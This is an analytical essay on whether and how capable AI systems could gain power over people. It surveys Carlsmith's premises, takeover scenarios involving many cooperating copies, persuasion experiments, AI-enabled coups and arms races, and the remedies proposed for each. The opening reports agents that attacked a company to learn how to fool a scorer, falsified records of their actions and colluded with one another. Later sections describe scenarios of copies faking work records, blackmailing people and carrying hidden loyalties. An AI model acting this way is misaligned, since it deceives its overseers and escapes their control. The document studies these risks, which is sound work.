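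Many of the exercises were impossible because of mistakes in their design. The agents soon found a way to work out the answers without doing the exercises, but they wrongly believed that an automated scorer would check how they had got them. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents seemed to carry out the attack mainly to understand this scorer, not to steal answers. The agents hoped to learn enough about it to fool it. In a summary of the investigation, Greenblatt (2026) lists less common reasons for joining in, including to find solutions to particular exercises or to gain access that the group could share.

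The agents broke into a company to get information, which writers on instrumental convergence expect many agents to want. They didn't need a drive to dominate anyone to do this. Agents working on different exercises all looked for information, wider access and help from one another, and some of their projects increased what the group could do in general. This is good evidence that capable AI systems can seek forms of power as a means to other goals, and it counts against LeCun's reassurance that systems which didn't evolve have no reason to seek power.

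The incident also weakens the evidence Thorstad took from his conversation with GPT-4o. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but joined in anyway. The agents thought research into cheating would be useful, and they were generally inclined to help their peers. If asked beforehand whether it was acceptable to attack a company to pass a test, they might well have said no.

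But the incident isn't a test of whether agents with many different final goals would seek power, because all the agents were trying to get a passing score, even though their exercises varied. About 95% of them were copies of one experimental model, which OpenAI called its "highly-persistent internal model", and nearly all the others were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. A thousand copies of a model trained to be less persistent might have given up.

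The agents' behaviour doesn't fit neatly into the usual list of instrumental goals either. Some volunteered for experiments that could make them fail their own exercises, and several ended their runs early to get information for the others. An agent that cared only about its own score would not have done this. One researcher noted that the agents had been trained to collaborate in some settings, which might explain why they followed one another's requests, but the investigators didn't examine how training had produced the behaviour.

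Nothing in the findings suggests that the agents wanted to disempower humanity. They tried to falsify records of their own actions, but in the cases the investigators saw, the agents' written reasoning was about deceiving the scorer. Greenblatt reports that they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. The written reasoning is the main evidence about their motives, but there was far too much for the investigators to read themselves. They relied heavily on other AI agents to analyse it, and those agents made mistakes. Under the terms agreed with OpenAI, the investigators also didn't study whether the agents would have done something more harmful in other circumstances, which we would need to know to test Thorstad's third claim.

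## How a capable AI system could come to hold power over people

Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice, but they have never controlled what happens to mice. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) uses this example to show that humans' power over other apes doesn't establish that a more intelligent species will always rule a less intelligent one. Even if an AI system were far more capable than people and wanted power as a means to its goals, it would still need a way to get it.

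### Carlsmith's six premises

Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, set out the case for worrying about AI in six premises and estimated how likely each was, assuming the earlier ones were true. The argument concerns AI systems that make plans, understand what they could gain from power over people, and outperform the best humans at some task that brings power today, such as science, persuasion or military strategy. Everything in the table would have to happen by 2070.

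| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build systems that won't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems in use seek power in ways that do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
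| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe, which drastically reduces how good the future could be | 95% | 5.1% |

The disempowerment premise, fifth in the table, covers the step from seeking power to having it. Carlsmith gives the four premises before it a combined probability of 13.5%. He thinks people would probably get the systems back under control even after a trillion dollars of damage, about six times what Hurricane Katrina cost. His total of 5.1% would rise to 12.8% if he were certain that people would fail, and fall to 1.3% if he gave them a 90% chance of succeeding. Someone who was sure of the first four premises would still get only 38% using Carlsmith's figures for the other two.

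Carlsmith gives 40% both to the premise about disempowerment and to the premise about how hard it is to build safe systems, so his total is equally sensitive to each. Researchers can look for evidence about the difficulty of building safe systems in existing models, but nobody has seen an AI system try to take power from a whole civilisation. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023), which restates Carlsmith's premises as a list of claims to check, also treats disempowerment as a separate claim from power-seeking.

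In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his total to more than 10%, without giving new figures for the separate premises. Greater confidence that such systems will exist by 2070 can't explain the whole increase, because even certainty about that would raise the total only to 7.9%. If only the disempowerment premise changed, its probability would have to rise from 40% to about 78%.

These numbers are very rough. Carlsmith's low and high estimates for each premise gave overall probabilities from about 1% to about 40%, and he admits that his central estimate depended partly on his mood. He also warns that a long list of premises can mislead. People hesitate to give any premise a very high probability, so the overall probability shrinks as the list grows. And a catastrophe could still happen if one of the premises were false. The exercise is most useful for finding where two people disagree. For example,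 they may agree that AI systems will seek power but disagree about how the systems could get it.

### One system outwits everyone

Bostrom uses the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead in technology and other resources that is large enough for complete world domination. An EA Forum (2020) entry on the term notes that whether a lead is large enough depends on the agent's situation, since technology that could have been enough to conquer the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. Carlsmith similarly expects that a future AI system would face better defences than those of 2021, some run by other AI systems.

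Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, summarises Bostrom's scenario in the Cold Takes essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*. An AI system sets off the kind of intelligence explosion that Good imagined and becomes vastly more capable than any human. It can then break into computers around the world, manipulate people, make a lot of money and design powerful weapons that are cheap and quick to build. It also plans better than its opponents, so it doesn't attempt anything that people could detect and stop.

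This scenario depends on the system getting far ahead before anyone can respond. In Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), an online discussion of Bostrom's chapter on the subject, participants considered an AI project with a budget of a billion dollars. Paul Christiano noted that the project would still be smaller than the world's armed forces if it became 1,000 times as productive, and would have only a modest share of the world economy if it became 10,000 times as productive. World output was then about $80 trillion a year, so an additional $10 trillion from the project would be a ninth of the new total.

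Another participant suggested that the project could steal what it couldn't produce. Christiano thought it more likely that somebody would seize the assets of such a rich firm by force. He agreed with Bostrom that a very fast jump in capability could give one project a decisive advantage, especially if most of the world didn't expect it. He saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional without such a jump.

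The participants also argued about Hernán Cortés and Francisco Pizarro, who seem to have conquered empires of millions with a few hundred men each. Some objected that European diseases had weakened the defenders, and that many local people who resented their rulers had fought for the Spanish. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later became known for his forecasts about AI, replied that an AI system could have allies too. For example, it might advise one side in a war between humans and end up in charge.

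Kokotajlo's reply is reasonable, but it means the system would need people's cooperation as well as better plans. In 1520 the Aztecs drove Cortés out of their capital with heavy losses. He recovered because the people of Tlaxcala sheltered his men, whom they could easily have killed, and later fought beside them.

An AI system could cause a catastrophe without dominating the world. For example, it could release a virus that killed so many people that nobody was left to run the power stations, and then stop working itself when the power failed.

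### Many copies outnumber people

Karnofsky thinks that AI systems could defeat humanity even if none of them were much more intelligent than a person. He imagines a system that can do anything a human can do when working remotely from a computer. Developers use far more computing power to train a system than to run one copy of it, so once they have finished training it, they can use the same machines to run a great many copies:

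number of copies = calculations used in training / calculations one copy uses in a year

Suppose that training takes 10^30 calculations and that running each copy takes 10^14 a second. A copy would use about 3 × 10^21 in a year, so the developer could run roughly 300 million copies for a year with as much computation as training took. Karnofsky, drawing on a report by Ajeya Cotra, estimates several hundred million copies for a system built around 2036. He compares this with 5–10% of the world's working-age population, or more than 100 times the personnel of the US armed forces. The copies could earn money and rent more computers, and their number might reach billions.

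The result depends heavily on how much computing each copy needs. If each one needed a hundred times as much to do the same work, there would be three million copies, which is more like the population of a city.

People could try to switch off the servers, but Karnofsky expects the copies to prepare for this before they show any hostility. The copies might use payment, deception or blackmail to get people to rent property and computers for them. On paper these would belong to humans, so the authorities might not notice anything wrong. Copies at a large company might also fake their work records so that the company believed they were earning money for it while they built up their own resources. If armies had already put AI systems in charge of drones, the copies could use the drones to defend themselves.

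Karnofsky assumes that the systems want to overthrow humanity and will work together to do it. He discusses why they would want this in other essays. He argues that a balance of power would not help if the systems on every side cooperated against humans. This is his reply to people who expect such a balance because many companies and governments will have AI.

Cooperation on that scale is a lot to assume. Karnofsky compares the systems to rebels who behave well until enough of them are ready to fight. Rebels take a risk whenever they approach someone, because that person may report them. Developers could increase this risk for AI systems by having some of them pose as conspirators. Copies of one model might trust one another more easily than human rebels do. Hundreds of OpenAI's agents did cooperate in the attack on Hugging Face, but they were all trying to pass the same kind of test. Carlsmith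 adds that a system could be better than the best individual humans and still lose to the best human organisations, which would have AI systems of their own.

### People hand over decisions

In "Gradual Disempowerment" (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues describe how people could lose power without any attack or conspiracy. They argue that economies and governments serve people partly because firms need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI systems did most work better and more cheaply, companies and governments would have less reason to care what people want. Changes in one area could also speed up changes in another. For example, a government that got most of its revenue from automated firms might pay more attention to those firms than to its voters.

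Something similar has happened in several countries whose governments live on oil revenue and need little from their citizens. But it isn't inevitable. Norway is still a democracy, probably because it already had strong institutions when it found oil.

An AI system could come to hold power over people without anyone planning it. Suppose a system makes 2,000 decisions a day for a company, and the manager responsible has time to check only 20. If she insisted on checking them all, the company would fall behind a competitor that didn't, and her employers might replace her with someone less careful.

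Carlsmith uses a thought experiment about very clever chimpanzees to illustrate the temptation to rely on capable but dangerous AI systems. The chimpanzees would design vaccines, invent clean energy technology and plan military campaigns if people rewarded them properly, but they would take power for themselves if they got a good opportunity. During a pandemic, people would want the vaccine. A political candidate who refused the chimpanzees' advice might lose an election to one who took it. Even if everyone controlled the chimpanzees carefully at first, people would keep finding new uses for them, and each one could give them another opportunity to take power.

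Kulveit's argument doesn't require AI to want something for itself, as the chimpanzees do. In his account, people could lose power to systems that do exactly what their users ask. It is unclear whether the loss would be permanent, as the disempowerment premise requires. People might notice the loss and pass laws to reverse it. But people can become so dependent on a system that the right to switch it off is of little use. A government today may have the legal power to shut down its electricity grid, but it could hardly do so.

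| Route to power | Intelligence it requires | Values it requires | What makes it possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| One system outwits everyone | Far above human level in several fields that bring power | Little enough concern for people to take over | A jump in capability that is too fast for others to answer |
| Many copies outnumber people | About that of a skilled person working remotely | The same lack of concern, and a shared willingness to cooperate | Huge numbers of copies, and preparations that nobody notices |
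| People hand over decisions | Enough to do most jobs better or more cheaply than people | No wish for power | Competition, and dependence that is hard to undo |

### The objection from authority

On the Dwarkesh Podcast website, Patel argues that people misunderstand power because they think of games like Go and Diplomacy, which reward strategic reasoning and leave out almost everything else. In the real world, he says, power comes mostly from the authority and trust to get many people to work with you. Donald Trump is powerful because hundreds of millions of people regard the American government as legitimate, and that government gives him a great deal of authority. A machine that could out-think him wouldn't automatically receive any of that authority.

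One participant in Grace's discussion suggested that the United States could have dominated the world in 1945 by using its first atomic bombs on Soviet cities. Grace replied that even if this were true, it would have been hard for any small group involved in making the bomb to do the same. The physicists at Los Alamos understood the weapon better than anyone, but they didn't decide where the air force would drop it.

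In an interview quoted in the Berkman Klein Center's *Meta on Trial + Is A.I. a 'Normal' Technology?* (2025), Narayanan says that an AI system's power depends on both the system and the environment in which people deploy it, and "that environment is something that we control". Narayanan and Kapoor also complain that both utopian and dystopian writers tend to treat AI as something like a separate species.

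According to Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence*, the economist Glen Weyl of Microsoft Research thinks superintelligence has existed for thousands of years in the form of corporations, democracies, religions and cultures, which can all do things that no individual can. His example is Japanese factories after the Second World War. When managers gave workers carefully chosen information about the whole production process, the workers found ways to improve their own part of it, though none of them could have learned everything about making a car.

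People govern corporations and states through laws, courts and elections, so Weyl's comparison suggests that they could govern AI too. Carlsmith replies in a footnote that human organisations are more capable than individuals in some ways but still depend on human abilities, and that human values guide them in ways that wouldn't apply to an organisation without humans. For example, if a company tells its staff to poison a river, they can refuse, resign or call a newspaper. AI staff might also refuse, but only if somebody had managed to give them values that made them refuse. Weyl himself warns that AI becomes dangerous when engineers separate it from people, because it then lacks the feedback that would keep it stable.

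People haven't always governed their corporations well either. The East India Company, a London trading firm, started to acquire territory in India in the eighteenth century. In 1765, after losing to the company's army, the Mughal emperor granted it the right to collect taxes in Bengal, one of the richest regions in the world. By the early nineteenth century it had more than 200,000 soldiers, most of them Indian. The British Parliament began to regulate it in 1773 but didn't end its rule until 1858, after a huge rebellion. The company did need authority, as Patel would expect, but the people who granted it had little choice.

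### Whether AI can persuade people

Authority depends on other people accepting it, so a very persuasive AI system might be able to gain some. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) report four experiments that tested whether AI systems are more persuasive than skilled humans. They recorded 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people.

In three of the experiments, participants rated from 0 to 100 how strongly they agreed with a position on British policy. They then exchanged text messages, usually for about 14 minutes, with a person or an AI system that tried to persuade them, and rated the position again. Nobody told them whether their partner was human. A comparison group chatted about a neutral topic instead.

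The human persuaders had good reasons to try hard. They included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, were paid for about eight hours of preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Forty-three of them came back for a second experiment after about eight hours of coaching. During the coaching, they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place.

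| Human persuaders | Average shift in opinion, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

In the fourth experiment, participants could give some or all of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. People who had talked to the AI gave about 21 pence more than those who had chatted about something else. People who had talked to professional canvassers, from a firm that used to raise money for the charity, gave about 7 pence more.

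AI's advantage seems to come mostly from how much it can write. The debaters took about a minute and a half to write a reply of 54 words, while the AI wrote 294 words in less than a second. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write about as slowly and briefly as a debater, it made only about 12 factual claims per conversation, down from 37, and did no better than the coached debaters. Inaccurate claims seemed to work about as well as accurate ones, and participants were very bad at noticing when a partner made false claims.

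So the study doesn't show that higher intelligence makes an agent more persuasive. But speed is also a capability, and an AI system trying to persuade people would have no reason to slow itself down. It could also hold thousands of these conversations at once.

The effects mostly wore off. In September 2026, 2,782 participants from the first three experiments rated the same positions again, typically ten months after the conversation. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. People from the charity experiment received another £1 after about four and a half months, and neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much of it they gave.

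A president's authority lasts because people accept it for years, and one conversation with an AI system produces nothing like that. Repeated conversations might have a more lasting effect, but nobody has tested this. For some purposes, though, an AI system would need to persuade someone only once. For example, an employee who gives away a password may regret it the next morning, but by then it is too late. We can infer little about such cases from the study, because giving away part of a £1 bonus is much easier than breaking a rule at work.

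The participants had also agreed to take part, and the researchers paid them. Outside an experiment, an AI system would first have to get people's attention. Hackenburg and colleagues note that platforms may check users' identities more strictly as AI becomes more powerful, which would make this harder. They add that the human persuaders were strangers to the participants, and that a friend or a doctor might do better. This fits Patel's view that trust matters more than cleverness.

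### Access that people grant, and whether they can take it back

Businesses already have good reasons to give an AI system access, so it may not need to persuade anyone. A programming assistant is much more useful if it can open a company's files and run its code, and a customer service system can't issue refunds without access to payments. Political campaigns reportedly use AI to exchange text messages with voters. Karnofsky expects that humans will do most of the work of making AI systems numerous and powerful, because it is profitable. In several tests in 2026, AI agents also gained access that nobody had given them.

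Patel's own forecast is closer to Kulveit's than to Bostrom's. He expects automated firms to beat other firms through ordinary competition, and doesn't expect a single AI to out-think everyone. His objection is therefore strong against a lone genius that takes over from a data centre, but much weaker against a scenario in which people hand over decisions, because they would then be giving AI systems authority themselves. Karnofsky's scenario falls between the two, since the AI copies start with the access that companies have given them and have to obtain the rest.

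Narayanan is right that people control the environment in which AI systems work, but thousands of companies and governments each control a small part of it. A bank can decide what its own AI system may do with customers' money, but not what other banks allow. In a 2026 interview with the magazine Persuasion, Narayanan argues that AI will take decades to transform society. If so, people should have time to notice mistakes and withdraw access they shouldn't have granted.

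How easily people could stop an AI system from gaining power depends on what it has already done. Carlsmith contrasts a system that tries to open a Bitcoin wallet, which its developers can simply shut down, with one that has copied itself onto an unknown number of computers around the world. He expects that people would catch and correct many early attempts to gain power, and that serious incidents would lead to new laws, product recalls and perhaps international agreements. Societies have held back from profitable technologies before. After several accidents, countries including the United States built far less nuclear power than they might have, and people have decided not to clone humans.

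But he gives several reasons early warnings might not be enough. Developers might correct what a system does without changing its goals. If they penalise it for lying, for example, it may learn to tell only lies they can't detect. More capable systems would also be better at predicting which attempts would fail, so people might see fewer incidents and wrongly conclude they had solved the problem.

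Even people who understood the danger might keep using risky AI systems. Carlsmith notes that scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and had begun to agree about climate change by the 1980s, but that the problem was still getting worse when he wrote. A company that gave up a profitable but risky AI system could lose its customers to a rival that kept using one, and the rival would then have more say over what such systems are allowed to do.

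## Who benefits if people keep control

Even if AI systems always do what their owners ask and never take power for themselves, they might still leave many people worse off. The claim that intelligence improves outcomes leaves open whose outcomes improve. Andreessen expects competition between companies to spread the gains. But human ingenuity has raised output enormously before, and the people or animals who produced that output have sometimes gained very little.

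### British workers, 1780 to 1900

In a 2009 paper, "Engels' Pause", the economic historian Robert Allen compared the growth in what British workers produced with the growth in what their wages could buy.

| Period | Output per worker | Real wages |
|---|---|---|
| 1780 to 1840 | +46% | +12% |
| 1840 to 1900 | +90% | +123% |

Suppose wages made up £60 of every £100 of output in 1780. By 1840 the £100 would have grown to £146 and the wages to about £67. Workers would have received £7 of the extra £46, and the other £39 would have gone to the owners of land and capital, whose income would have nearly doubled. Workers did much better after 1840, but by then someone who had started work in 1780 had probably died.

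In *Power and Progress* (2023), the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson use Britain's Industrial Revolution to argue that new technology doesn't automatically benefit most people. They say the result depends on which machines people choose to build and whether workers have enough power to claim a share of the gains. Early textile machines mostly replaced skilled workers. Few working men could vote, and Parliament banned trade unions from 1799 to 1824. Later technologies such as the railways created many new kinds of job, and workers gained votes and legal unions.

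The wage figures are disputed. Gregory Clark, another economic historian, published an index in 2005 in which real wages rose considerably more during these decades. Allen traced much of the difference to how Clark measured the cost of living. War and population growth, as well as machines, influenced wages. Britain was at war with France for most of the years from 1793 to 1815, and its population roughly doubled between 1780 and 1840.

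Allen himself puts less weight on politics in explaining the pause. The new machines made capital scarce, so profits rose first. Owners reinvested those profits, and eventually there was enough capital to raise demand for workers and therefore their pay.

Both explanations assume that owners need workers. In Allen's, owners need people to run the additional machines, and in Acemoglu and Johnson's, they have to worry about strikes. If AI could do the workers' jobs, additional machines might not raise wages, and a strike might not stop production.

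### Chickens under human rule

Farm animals have never been able to go on strike. People now kill more than 70 billion chickens a year and have applied a great deal of intelligence to producing them. In 2014 Martin Zuidhof and colleagues raised chickens from breeding lines of 1957, 1978 and 2005 on the same feed. At eight weeks, the birds weighed an average of 0.9 kg, 1.8 kg and 4.2 kg respectively.

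Breeding chickens for fast growth gave people cheap meat, but it was bad for the chickens. In 2008 Toby Knowles and colleagues reported that, of about 51,000 British chickens at an average age of 40 days, 27.6% walked poorly and 3.3% could hardly walk at all. Breeders didn't want lame chickens, but they selected for growth because customers paid for meat and few asked how the birds walked.

The existence of these chickens counts as a success only if their lives are worth living, even if most of them would never have existed without people. People can also decide to treat animals better. For example, the European Union banned the barest cages for laying hens from 2012 because enough voters cared.

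Whoever controls AI will probably care more about other people than most of us care about chickens, so people shouldn't expect the same treatment. But the comparison does show that a species can become more numerous and more productive under a cleverer one while its members live badly. British workers, unlike the chickens, could eventually bargain by withholding their labour.

### Aligned with whom

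The philosophers Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that successful alignment brings a danger of its own. They discuss AI that is better than people at virtually every kind of thinking, which is close to what Bostrom calls superintelligence. Their argument has these premises:

1. Such a system could dominate humanity if it tried.
2. If it is misaligned, it may well try, because power would help it achieve most goals.
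3. If it is aligned with certain people, it will do what they want.
4. Some of those people may want to dominate everyone else.

A misaligned system might take power from everybody, and an aligned one might give its controllers power over everybody else. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung call the first outcome a takeover catastrophe and the second a misuse catastrophe. They think both risks are substantial.

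They consider two main objections to the second premise. The first is that extreme power might be little more useful to an agent than moderate power. They reply that this depends on the goal. An agent that only wanted to have fun tonight wouldn't need extreme power, but one that wanted to create as much pleasure as possible, everywhere and for ever, could always use more resources. The second objection is that a trained system might follow a jumble of habits instead of one clear goal. They answer that a system this capable would almost certainly be able to plan, and that habits can include grabbing power. They accept that systems with limited goals might be less dangerous even if misaligned.

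Whether the third premise holds depends on whom the system is aligned with. A system aligned only with a company's five directors would give no weight to anyone else, but a system could instead serve every being whose interests matter morally, presumably including chickens. Alignment therefore doesn't by definition lead to misuse. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung doubt that developers could rely on this in practice, because somebody who gained control of the system could use the same alignment techniques to change whom it serves.

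Developers commonly train language models to be helpful, honest and harmless by having people compare answers and rewarding the kind they prefer. Helpfulness and honesty make a model more useful to both pharmacists and poisoners. Training for harmlessness makes it less useful to poisoners, but a small amount of further training can undo this. Engineers can also make a model more honest by changing the patterns of activity inside it, and they can use the same technique just as easily to make it less honest. Even corrigibility, the willingness to accept correction, would help a thief who wanted to give a stolen system new goals.

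Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung conclude that several current alignment techniques probably increase the risk of misuse. This seems right, since hardly anyone could carry out a long plan with a system that ignored instructions. But it isn't a reason to give up on alignment, as they themselves say. Let a be the probability that alignment succeeds, t the risk of a takeover catastrophe if it fails, and m the risk of a misuse catastrophe if it succeeds. The total risk is then

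(1 − a)t + am

If t is 50% and m is 10%, raising a from 50% to 90% lowers the total from 30% to 14%, even though the part from misuse rises from 5% to 9%. If m were 60%, the same change would raise the total from 55% to 59%. Better alignment reduces the total whenever m is smaller than t. It also gives m more weight in the total, so people who expect alignment to succeed have the strongest reason to worry about who will be in charge.

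Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think some methods could lower one risk without raising the other. They favour research on robustness, which keeps a system's behaviour stable when users try to trick it or it encounters something unfamiliar. A perfectly robust system with bad goals would be very hard to correct, though. They also see promise in AI control, which means monitoring and restricting a system so that it can't do much harm even if it tries. But an owner who runs the monitoring can ignore the alarms, so AI control protects other people from the owner only if somebody outside can check it.

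They put most weight on governance. Independent risk assessments, legal liability for harm and checks on who rents large amounts of computing power should make both catastrophes less likely, or at least not make either more likely. They expect governance to do more against misuse than against a sudden takeover, because laws can restrain people but would do little to restrain a system that had already become more powerful than the state.

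### Rulers who no longer need people

In August 1991, hardliners in the Soviet government tried to seize power in Moscow. They wanted the KGB's elite Alpha unit to storm the Russian parliament, where Boris Yeltsin was leading the resistance, but the unit's officers refused. The coup collapsed within three days.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, argue that advanced AI could let one person hold power without anybody's cooperation. At present, even a dictator needs soldiers to fight, officials to carry out orders and workers to keep the economy going. Any of them can refuse, so the dictator has to keep enough of them content. If AI systems and robots could do all of this work, strikes and civil disobedience would achieve little, and the ruler could eventually replace even the allies who had helped in the coup.

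The simplest way for a leader to seize power with AI is to insist that AI systems obey him. Davidson and colleagues imagine an army that rushes to buy robot soldiers because a rival is arming. The developers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody specifies what they should do when the two conflict. Some of the robots then obey an illegal order. A similar problem could arise at a company that trains an AI engineer to follow any legal instruction, because the steps that prepare a coup might all be legal.

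AI systems could also be secretly loyal to somebody. Suppose the head of an AI company has replaced most of its engineers with AI systems that answer only to him. He tells them to build a hidden loyalty into the next generation, which then builds it into the one after that. Years later an army might buy the descendants of those systems, test them and find nothing wrong. Davidson and colleagues point out that researchers have already trained models to hide their aims, but only in basic ways that are easy to discover. They expect hidden loyalties to become much harder to find, especially if the company's AI is more advanced than the auditors'.

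A small group could also gain an advantage if only it had access to the best AI. It could put millions of copies to work on military research, hacking, propaganda or the search for loopholes in a constitution. The AI systems might be less likely than human researchers to tell a journalist what they were building. The group wouldn't need to defeat the whole army. According to Davidson and colleagues, coups have succeeded with only a few battalions when the rest of the army couldn't or didn't intervene.

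These scenarios require AI far more capable than any that existed when Davidson and colleagues wrote, and some also require armies or governments to hand it a great deal of work. Their report does not estimate how many leaders would try to seize power. AI soldiers trained to refuse illegal orders might even be safer than human ones, since they would have no families to fear for. Davidson and colleagues also note that it is hard to specify how AI should behave in a constitutional crisis, when the courts and the president disagree about what the law is.

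A coup could also increase the risk from misaligned AI. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *AI-enabled coups* argues that somebody who seizes power with AI has to trust it and can't easily use people to keep it in check. Misaligned systems could then take power. The formula above leaves this out, because it counts misuse only when alignment has succeeded.

### What a race would add

A government might accept these dangers because it fears another country's AI more. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, warn the United States against racing China to superintelligence for three reasons: it could lose, a race could cause a war, and people could lose control of the winning system.

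War could start because neither side would know how strong the other was. Spies can count missiles, but nobody can reliably measure what an AI system can do, so both governments might expect to win. Either might also hand decisions about nuclear weapons to AI to save time. A government that thought its rival was about to gain a decisive lead might attack its data centres first. Rendall and colleagues admit that this is uncertain, because both countries have nuclear weapons and their leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. They worry more about a crisis over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.

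A race makes loss of control more likely because it leaves less time for safety research and rewards whoever skips it. It also gives the least careful developer the most influence. If ten projects each have an independent 5% chance of wrongly deciding that a dangerous system is safe to release, the chance that at least one makes this mistake is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Philosophers call this problem the unilateralist's curse. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 survey that found 72 projects in 37 countries aiming at AI with general abilities, though few could have had the resources to build a superintelligence.

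Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, drew the opposite conclusion in a 2024 essay. He argued that a country with a healthy lead could use some of it to make its AI safe. Rendall and colleagues reply that the United States might not choose to use its lead this way, that China might not wait passively, and that an American monopoly could help a would-be American dictator. The first reply is the most important, because the fear that made a country race also gives it a reason to keep going once it has a lead.

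Rendall and colleagues see little sign that China is racing. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who says the claim that China is racing has been "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". China's public behaviour can't rule out a secret programme. But if Rendall and colleagues are right, American policy intended to win a race with China could provoke one.

They recommend sharing solutions to the alignment problem even with rivals, since no country benefits when another loses control of its AI. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, locks that prevent unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon. The precedent is encouraging, but sharing an alignment technique is more complicated because it would also help the other government build AI that obeys orders to act against its citizens.

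### Remedies and their costs

A government could put all of its country's work on the most powerful AI into one accountable project. The project would have no domestic competitor to race against, and it could spend more on safety and on protecting its systems from theft. But Davidson and colleagues think that centralising AI could significantly increase the risk of a coup. Nobody outside the project would know enough to audit it, and an audit by its own AI systems would be worthless if they shared a secret loyalty. The government would also depend on one supplier for its most powerful AI. If a country goes ahead anyway, Davidson and colleagues want courts, legislators from every major party and preferably allied governments to oversee the project. They also want several companies to have the right to sell access to what it builds.

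An international project would spread control more widely, but governments would have to agree to it. In 1946 the United States proposed an international authority to control atomic energy, and the Soviet Union rejected the plan.

Several competing holders of power could keep one another in check. An army that bought its AI from three companies could use each company's systems to monitor the others'. Davidson and colleagues propose that no single person should direct enough military AI to stage a coup. But competition also brings back the race and the unilateralist's curse. These problems should be less severe among companies that have to obey the same safety laws than among countries, which have no government above them.

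Wide access would stop a small group from keeping the best AI for itself, but some abilities are too dangerous to give to everyone. Davidson and colleagues would share help with political strategy widely, give hacking abilities first to the people who defend important computers, and restrict weapons design, with several public bodies watching. Publishing a model so that anyone can download it also helps independent researchers study it, but Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung note that anyone who downloads a model can also remove its safety training. Access also doesn't make people equal, because a person with a laptop and one copy of a model is still much weaker than a company that can run a million copies.

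A slower pace would give researchers time to work on alignment and legislators time to pass laws. It would also delay whatever good AI might do. Malaria kills about 600,000 people a year, so if AI were going to end it, a one-year delay would mean about that many more deaths. A slowdown also has to include everyone who could otherwise take the lead. Rendall and colleagues point out that better methods will probably let people build superintelligence with ordinary hardware eventually. Enforcing the slowdown would then require more and more surveillance.

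All of these remedies have drawbacks, but outside audits, whistleblower protections and limits on how much military AI one person commands would help whichever remedy is chosen. These measures also have much smaller drawbacks than a long pause or a single world project.

Governments have so far agreed to very little. According to the Associated Press article *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. NDTV Profit reported that the accord is voluntary and unenforceable in court. Gizmodo reported that on 4 October Trump chose Jay Clayton, his director of national intelligence, to lead the government's work on superintelligence. An external auditor with enough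 access could make it harder for a company's executives to misuse AI. An agreement between companies and a president does much less to restrain the president, and Davidson and colleagues list heads of state among the people most likely to stage an AI-enabled coup.

The talks with China are at an early stage too. Axios reported that the two countries agreed in late September to hold a dialogue on superintelligence and planned to meet again by November. The American side also announced a channel for discussing AI incidents, which might stop an accident from turning into a war but doesn't limit what either country builds.

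### Whether the defences concentrate power

Narayanan tells people to worry about unchecked capitalism rather than superintelligence. He objects that many proposed defences against superintelligence would concentrate power in companies and governments and leave society less resilient.

He and Kapoor develop the objection in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, which is mainly about stopping dangerous AI from spreading. Governments have limited the spread of nuclear weapons partly because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get. They argue that AI has no equivalent, and that models anybody can download are only months behind the best ones. A government serious about stopping the spread would have to license new models, restrict published ones and perhaps control where researchers could travel. It would need more powers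 whenever the technology improved.

They give the example of encryption, which the American government once tried to restrict because criminals could use it. It limited exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Courts and later administrations relaxed the rules, and encryption now protects online banking and shopping.

Kapoor and Narayanan would invest in resilience, the ability to withstand harm and recover from it. Governments could pay experts to look for security flaws in hospitals and power grids, and require companies that make synthetic DNA to screen their orders. These measures would help wherever an attack came from. Software that finds security flaws far faster than people can has been freely available for years, and it has mostly made computers safer because defenders use it too. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that schools,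 hospitals and small government agencies will still be at real risk.

Kapoor and Narayanan's objection is strong against licensing and secrecy, which would give officials a great deal of discretion, but weaker against defences that divide power. They themselves support transparency and audits, which would make a coup harder. They also pay less attention to how AI could concentrate power if governments did nothing. Screening DNA orders, for example, helps protect people from terrorists, but it wouldn't stop a president from using an army of obedient robots against them.

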